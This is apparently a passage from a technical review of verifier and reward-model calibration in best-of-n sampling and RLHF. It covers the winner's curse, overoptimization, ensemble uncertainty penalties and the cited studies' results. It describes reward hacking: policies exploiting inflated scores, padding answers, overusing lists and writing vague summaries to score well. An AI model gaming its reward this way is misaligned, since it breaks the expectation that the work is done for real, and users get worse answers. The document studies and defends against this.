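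In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that uses rival answers in this way. It is a single transformer layer that reads the policy's hidden states for all the sampled answers and estimates the chance that each is correct. They trained it on 64 answers to each of 224 mathematics problems, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its Brier score was 0.039 when given all 64 answers. A version with the same design scored 0.082 when given one answer at a time, so the improvement came from access to the rival answers rather than from a larger network.

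The verifier's confidence in the answers it selected was also better calibrated than the confidence of verifiers that scored each answer separately. On AMC12, another competition, its best-of-64 accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. These gains were consistent only with about 16 or more answers, and all the tests used mathematics.

Selection can also make the policy's stated confidence less accurate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers a system that acts only on answers whose stated confidence clears a threshold, on a task where the true chance of success is below that threshold. If a reward model never scores a less confident answer above a more confident one on such a task, best-of-n can worsen calibration even when the scores contain no noise. Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer high confidence, which would make this more likely.

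### Why more samples can make the winner worse

Some judges only accept or reject an answer. If a policy is right 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 27% of all answers are right and accepted and 14% are wrong and accepted, so 66% of accepted answers are right. Ten samples contain at least one right answer 97% of the time, but picking among the accepted ones gives a right answer at most 66% of the time, no matter how many samples the developer draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about unit tests and AI judges, which let some wrong solutions pass.

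When the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer, the limit is instead the accuracy of answers at the very top of the score range. Iyengar derives the exact formula:

accuracy = sum over scores of (Rⁿ − Qⁿ) × (share of answers with that score that are right)

Here R is the share of all answers with that score or a lower one, and Q is the share with a lower one. The difference Rⁿ − Qⁿ is the chance that the winner has that score. Suppose the answers to every prompt are distributed like this:

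| Judge's score | Share of answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 48% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 40% |

The judge's ECE is only 0.011, because its one error affects 2% of answers. But the winner increasingly comes from that 2% as n grows:

| n | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the winner | 49% | 65% | 65% | 62% | 48% | 40% |

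A strictly increasing correction can't help, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Histogram binning could help, because it would lower scores of 0.95 to 0.40 and so change the ranking. Accuracy would then approach 70%. But a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers would contain only about 20 with a score of 0.95, so the developer would learn more about this error by labelling the answers the judge picks.

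*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case outside language models. A model that predicts treatment effects can have an arbitrarily small average error on past data, yet the treatment it selects can have none of the predicted benefit, because the selected treatment comes from a different distribution than the data.

Dorner et al. (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy at large n generally can't be predicted from accuracy at small n. In the table, for example, the results up to n = 4 give no sign of the later fall. Dorner et al. also prove that sampling until an answer passes a threshold beats best-of-n with the same compute, and that both methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited samples.

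### Finding the best n

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as the number of sampled answers, n, grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, the best n is where it peaks. The theorem is too broad as stated because it allows any bounded measure of true quality.

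Suppose answers in the lower half of the judge's scores are right 20% of the time. Answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles are right 80% of the time, those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles are right 20% of the time, and those above that are always right. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gives an accuracy of 49% with one sample, 75% with 8, 24% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000, so accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is the usual picture of overoptimization.

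Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both judge scores and true scores. It first converts the judge's scores to percentiles, so it works equally well whether or not the scores are calibrated. It can also tune a softer rule that picks answer i with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score of i). As λ grows, the choice goes from nearly random to the same as best-of-n.

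In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They made the judge's scores agree with true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the disagreement affected the top 5%, the softer rule with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

A second experiment used small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. Where the quality of best-of-n answers rose and then fell as n increased, choosing the right n or λ kept it near its peak. When a small model consistently ranked answers wrongly, ignoring its scores worked best. The method needs true scores for some answers, and if quality has several turning points, it could settle on the wrong one.

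### How much error selection can amplify

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the harm from a judge's errors using its mean squared error on the policy's ordinary answers to a prompt. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the judge's Brier score on that prompt. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on chosen answers is at most n times as large. With a Brier score of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a random answer but could reach 0.4 on the answer chosen from 16.

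Up to constant factors, the loss compared with an ideal policy is at most

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward, ε² is the mean squared error and C measures how rarely the policy writes good answers. If 5% of its answers are right and the ideal policy chooses evenly among those, C is 20. The first term falls as sampling finds better answers, while the second grows as selection finds more of the judge's errors. These are worst-case limits, and a judge whose errors don't favour the wrong answers may do much better.

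Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic alternative. It gives zero weight to answers that score below a cutoff, and above the cutoff the weight rises in proportion to the score. With an exponential weight, a few wrongly inflated scores could dominate the choice. They prove that the method's guarantee doesn't deteriorate as the number of answers grows, unlike that of best-of-n.

The comparison of the two methods used a budget of 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with one ordinary answer.

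| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-n with the weakest reward model did worse than picking an answer at random. With the two strongest reward models, the pessimistic method had no advantage, even at its best setting. Many of the differences on other tasks were within the noise.

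A judge that selects well on one subject can do badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect verifiers, on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's choice was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per answer.

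More judge calls help only if their errors differ. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed final accuracy. On GPQA, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points when choosing among 64 samples.

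### Setting n by the estimated chance of success

Sampling 64 answers to every prompt wastes compute on easy ones. If a policy has a chance p of answering correctly, the number of samples needed for at least one right answer with probability C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 99%, the formula gives 2 samples when p is 0.9, 7 when it is 0.5 and 21 when it is 0.2. Unlike ranking, this calculation depends on the probability itself. If a judge estimates 0.9 when the true chance is 0.2, two samples will contain a right answer only 36% of the time. The formula also assumes that the judge can identify the right answer.

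Park and colleagues took the estimate from a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. Each score can be read as the chance that the policy will finish the solution correctly. Before correction, the estimates were usually too high, especially for weak policies and hard problems. With R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the policy, ECE was 0.110 on MATH500 and 0.508 on AIME.

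To correct the reward model's estimates, the researchers generated solutions to 500 training problems, cut them off at various steps and had the policy finish each one several times. They labeled each partial solution with the share of its completions that were correct. They then retrained the reward model's output layer to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the chance of success. With the median as the estimate, ECE fell to 0.086 on MATH500 and 0.069 on AIME. To choose n, the number of answers to sample, they used the 10th percentile, because overestimating the chance of success would lead them to sample too few. They still used the original scores to pick the best answer.

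The table gives accuracy with at most 64 samples per problem. The last column also shows the average number of samples as a share of 64.

| Test set | Policy | One answer | Best-of-64 | Adaptive n, uncorrected | Adaptive n, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% (64%) |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% (23%) |
| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% (31%) |
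| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% (91%) |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% (96%) |

The uncorrected estimates were so optimistic that the method drew about one sample per problem and lost nearly all the benefit of best-of-n. With corrected estimates, it kept most of that benefit on MATH500 while using far fewer samples. It saved few samples on AIME because hard problems needed nearly the full budget. The two AIME results moved in opposite directions by 7 to 9 points despite using almost as many samples as best-of-64, so these changes are probably mostly noise from a small test set.

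A developer should also compare adaptive sampling with a smaller fixed n that uses the same compute on average, because the first few samples usually bring most of the gain. Errors matter more when a process reward model guides every step of a solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that seemingly harmless errors can grow as generation continues and make standard methods fail badly.

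### Stopping early and abstaining

Stopping as soon as an answer scores above a threshold also saves compute, but it doesn't avoid the winner's curse. In the easy-and-hard example, sampling up to eight answers and stopping at the first one scored 0.8 produces answers that are right 55% of the time, the same as best-of-8. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on the answers at which sampling stopped, using the same threshold and limit.

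Better scores can save a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues' verifier can also score intermediate answers while the policy is still writing 64 solutions in parallel. On MATH, it used less than half the tokens to match the highest accuracy of the verifiers that scored answers individually. In Iyengar's simulation on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first program that passed the public tests used 5% to 25% less compute, with nearly the same success rate.

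The right threshold depends on how many attempts the agent gets. When an agent had one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this discarded correct fixes with no other attempt to replace them. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. A strict threshold may still make sense with one attempt if a wrong fix does more harm than no fix, but both count as failures in these success rates.

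Like a fitted correction, a threshold can stop working when the policy changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. After he reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9.

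## Using estimates of reward uncertainty in RLHF

A reward model may give a 50% chance that one response is better than another because raters disagree or because the model hasn't learned enough to predict their preferences. Only the second kind of uncertainty calls for caution. Developers can estimate it and respond by lowering the reward, making a smaller training update or getting another judgment. In experiments, ensembles of reward models have reduced overoptimization but not eliminated it, because the models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes.

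### Why a calibrated probability is not enough

Suppose a policy tries many answer formats that were absent from the reward model's training data. Half of the formats beat ordinary answers 90% of the time, and the other half win only 10% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish these formats and predicts a 50% win rate for each is perfectly calibrated across the whole set, but a policy that settles on one format has an even chance of picking a bad one. If raters were instead evenly split on every format, the reward model would predict the same 50%, and the policy's choice would hardly matter.

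*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) consults a stronger judge only when the reward model lacks knowledge, rather than whenever its probability is close to 50%. A probability near 50% may instead reflect disagreement among raters, which a better judge can't resolve.

### How to estimate what a reward model doesn't know

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds and measure the spread of their scores. To save compute, the models can share one language model and differ only in a small output network or an adapter (a small set of added weights).

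Under the Bradley–Terry model, each ensemble member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, so scores from different members can't be compared directly. Suppose one member scores two answers 0 and 1, and another scores them 10 and 5. They rank the answers differently, but a rule that takes the lowest score for each answer would use only the first member's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts only the difference between their scores.

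A Bayesian last layer needs just one model. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and a linear layer turns z into a score. The uncertainty of that score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up, over all training pairs, how the chosen and rejected answers differed in z, plus a small constant. If z were a single number, 100 training pairs that differed by 1 would give an answer with z = 1 an uncertainty of about 0.1, and four such pairs would give about 0.5. The estimate is therefore high for answers with features that the training pairs rarely compared. It fails if the language model gives a strange answer nearly the same z as a familiar one.

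Other reward models output a probability distribution. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a probability for each rating, and its tuning step uses labels for quality levels to concentrate the probability in the matching part of the rating scale. This method was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models. But a wide distribution can reflect disagreement among raters as easily as the model's lack of knowledge. To separate the two, a developer could train several such models and measure how much their average ratings differ.

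### Lowering the reward for uncertain answers

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine an ensemble's scores. For example, five reward models might give answer A scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and answer B scores of −2, 3, 4, 5 and 5.

| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | average − λ × variance | 1.8 | −0.4 |
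| Lowest member | lowest score | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A policy trained on the mean would favour B, but one trained with either of the other two rules would favour A, because one model gave B a very low score. If that score is wrong, the more cautious rules lead the policy to favour the worse answer.

The size of λ is usually a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

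reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

The formula assumes an adversary that can make low scores more likely but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence for doing so. When β is large, the adversary can change little, and the formula gives the mean score. As β approaches 0, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ = 1/(2β).

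With β = 1, the formula gives A a reward of 1.8 and B a reward of −0.4, the same as the variance penalty in the table. With β = 0.1, it gives 1.2 and −1.8, but the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) = 5 gives B a reward of −31, far below any member's score. A developer who trains with a weak KL penalty should not use 1/(2β) for λ without checking the results. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty only for simplicity, and a developer could choose a separate value for each.

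A small ensemble also measures variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is 71% of the true variance, so a penalty that should be 3.4 would often come out between 1.0 and 5.8. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence that its choice of λ trains a better policy.

### What ensembles did in early tests

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues', using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

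With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. The shape of the curves is more informative, because it shows that with noisy labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered true quality, while using the variance penalty or its lowest member's score did not.

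Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. On held-out pairs, these models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

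An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining did better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task with best-of-n, the chosen summaries beat the original policy's 90.0% of the time with the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results.

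Even the more varied ensembles rewarded some bad habits. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpful-assistant data contained lists, but after RLHF with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

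Penalizing the spread of the members' scores cannot prevent this, because the members agree. If raters slightly prefer longer summaries in the training data, every member can learn that longer is better and apply that rule to lengths outside the training data. Changing the random seed does not change this pattern in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data.

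In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the scores of two preference models drifted apart during policy training. Because both models had the same pretraining, the gap between their scores may understate how inflated the reward had become.

### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* tested four ways to estimate ignorance under the same conditions:

| Method | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Output networks | Spread of 20 small networks on one frozen language model |
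| Adapters | Spread of 8 adapters, each with its own output layer |
| Dropout | Spread of a DPO-trained model's implied rewards over 20 runs, each with random parts switched off |
| Bayesian layer | The formula for u, on a frozen language model |

Each method gives an answer a score and an interval around it. The researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap, and combine confidence with accuracy in one ranking score:

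(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 50 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, five of them confidently. Its ranking score is 50/84 − 5/36 = 0.46. Each confident mistake lowers the score more than a confident correct answer raises it, because there are fewer wrong answers to divide by.

They measured calibration with ECE and a second metric for the intervals. If two answers score 1 and 0, each plus or minus 0.5, the gap lies between 0 and 2, and the chance that the first is better lies between 50% and 88%. The second metric measures only how far the observed frequency falls outside such bounds. A model whose bounds were always 0% and 100% would get a perfect result, so this metric is useful only alongside the ranking score.

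The researchers trained on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, generally worked better than starting from an ordinary Qwen3 model. The two methods that freeze the language model gained the most from this, because they can't improve the features it produces. Adapters and dropout did better than those two methods when starting from an ordinary Qwen3 model.

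The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the output networks scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. ECE mostly stayed below 0.10. The intervals were usually well calibrated, but their error rose sharply for the output networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policies, so that the quirks of policy training wouldn't affect its comparison of uncertainty estimates. It therefore doesn't show whether better estimates lead to better policies. Its benchmark, RewardBench, contains fixed answers that no policy has optimized against these reward models. A method could rank first on it and still give poor uncertainty estimates for the answers a policy produces during RLHF.

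### Shrinking the update

Instead of lowering the reward, a developer can give uncertain answers less influence on the policy. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this in GRPO. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating, and held-out ratings determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time. They convert the interval's width into a noise variance N for each answer and calculate

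advantage = S / (S + N) × (reward − group average) / √S

where S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. An answer with a large N gets an advantage close to zero.

In one example, a user asks for a brief tip. The reward model scores a good reply 8 and a long, padded one 20, and the average score of the four replies is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good reply an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If N is 100 for the padded reply and 1 for the others, the padded reply's advantage falls to about 0.40, but the good reply's advantage also falls to −0.22. The formula still uses the inflated group average, so training continues to discourage the good reply. A weighted average that gave the padded reply less influence would address this.

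The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of HelpSteer answers with the narrowest intervals, the model's mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.611 for an ordinary model on a random half. The intervals are informative on answers like those in the training data, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable when the policy moves far from that data.

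*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a small change to the reward model's parameters could turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative. This question suits GRPO because the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

### Asking for a stronger judge or a new label

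*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge that is weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees must detect when its judgments are unreliable, so that it can request guidance. Xu and colleagues tested this idea during policy training. Their reward model predicts the gap in score between two responses and divides it by an uncertainty factor, which starts at 1 and grows for pairs unlike the training data. A predicted gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring response a 90% chance of being preferred when the factor is 1, and 83% when it is 1.4. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower judge.

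The table gives accuracy when R1 judged about a quarter of the pairs.

| Test set | Reward model alone | R1 on uncertain pairs | R1 on random pairs | R1 on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random, but the benefit for the trained policy was less certain. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on about 20,000 prompts and tested on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when R1 judged a similar number of random pairs. But when R1 judged only 6% of pairs, chosen at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%. A few verdicts from a better judge are unlikely to have done real harm, so differences of one or two points may be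 noise.

The method also treats every verdict from R1 as nearly certain unless it is a tie. Running R1 several times on each comparison and recording the share of votes for each answer would show which verdicts were close, but would multiply the compute needed.

New human labels are the other option. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the pair whose label should teach the reward model most:

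information gain = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, and is 1 bit for an even chance. The expected information gain from a label is the entropy of the reward models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If ten reward models all give 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0, so there is no reason to collect the label. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In tests on simulated control tasks, the method needed as few labels as the alternatives or fewer, but it was not tested on language models.

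When a reward model is uncertain about an answer, developers should thus give that answer higher priority for labelling and lower its reward in policy training. A developer who only lowers the reward may keep the policy away from good answers indefinitely, because the reward model is never trained on them.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A policy trained on score minus an uncertainty penalty can raise its reward without improving its answers, by finding answers whose scores are inflated or whose estimated uncertainty is too low. Optimization favours answers with both errors, for the same reason that the winner in best-of-n tends to have an inflated score. The uncertainty estimate is therefore likely to be worst on the answers the trained policy writes.

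Process reward models learn the chance of success from a particular policy's attempts, so their estimates can be wrong for another policy in a way that an ensemble can't detect. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the total error into the model's error about the original policy and the difference between that policy's chance of success and the current one's. If the model estimates an 80% chance of success, but the original policy would succeed 70% of the time and the current one 50%, the total error is 30 points, of which 20 come from the change of policy. An ensemble whose members all agreed on 70% would still be 20 points too high. In tests with a weaker policy, the estimates were too high on familiar problems and further off on unfamiliar ones.

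*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies kept closer to the reference model during offline training can exploit the reward more when they later train on their own new answers. Early caution therefore doesn't remove the need to check the reward on unfamiliar answers.

To find out whether the uncertainty estimate still works, a developer can label pairs of responses from the latest policy and count the reward model's errors on the pairs it is confident about. Suppose it was wrong on 5 of 100 such pairs at the start of training and is wrong on 20 of 100 now. Rater disagreement contributes some errors at both points, but it can't easily explain the increase. The developer should also check that errors are still more common where the estimated uncertainty is high. If they are equally common at all levels of estimated uncertainty, the uncertainty penalty only adds noise to the reward.

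A policy trained with a penalty on the spread will lower the average spread whether or not its answers improve, so a low average is not reassuring by itself. A better warning sign comes from a reward model not used in training, preferably one with different pretraining and preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with a language model that had not seen the preference data than when they used a larger reward model trained on that data.

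Developers can detect some errors shared by the models in an ensemble without any labels, by tracking simple features of the answers, such as length, lists and copied text, and comparing them with the training data. If the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to half, people should judge some of those answers before training continues, even if the ensemble closely agrees on their scores.
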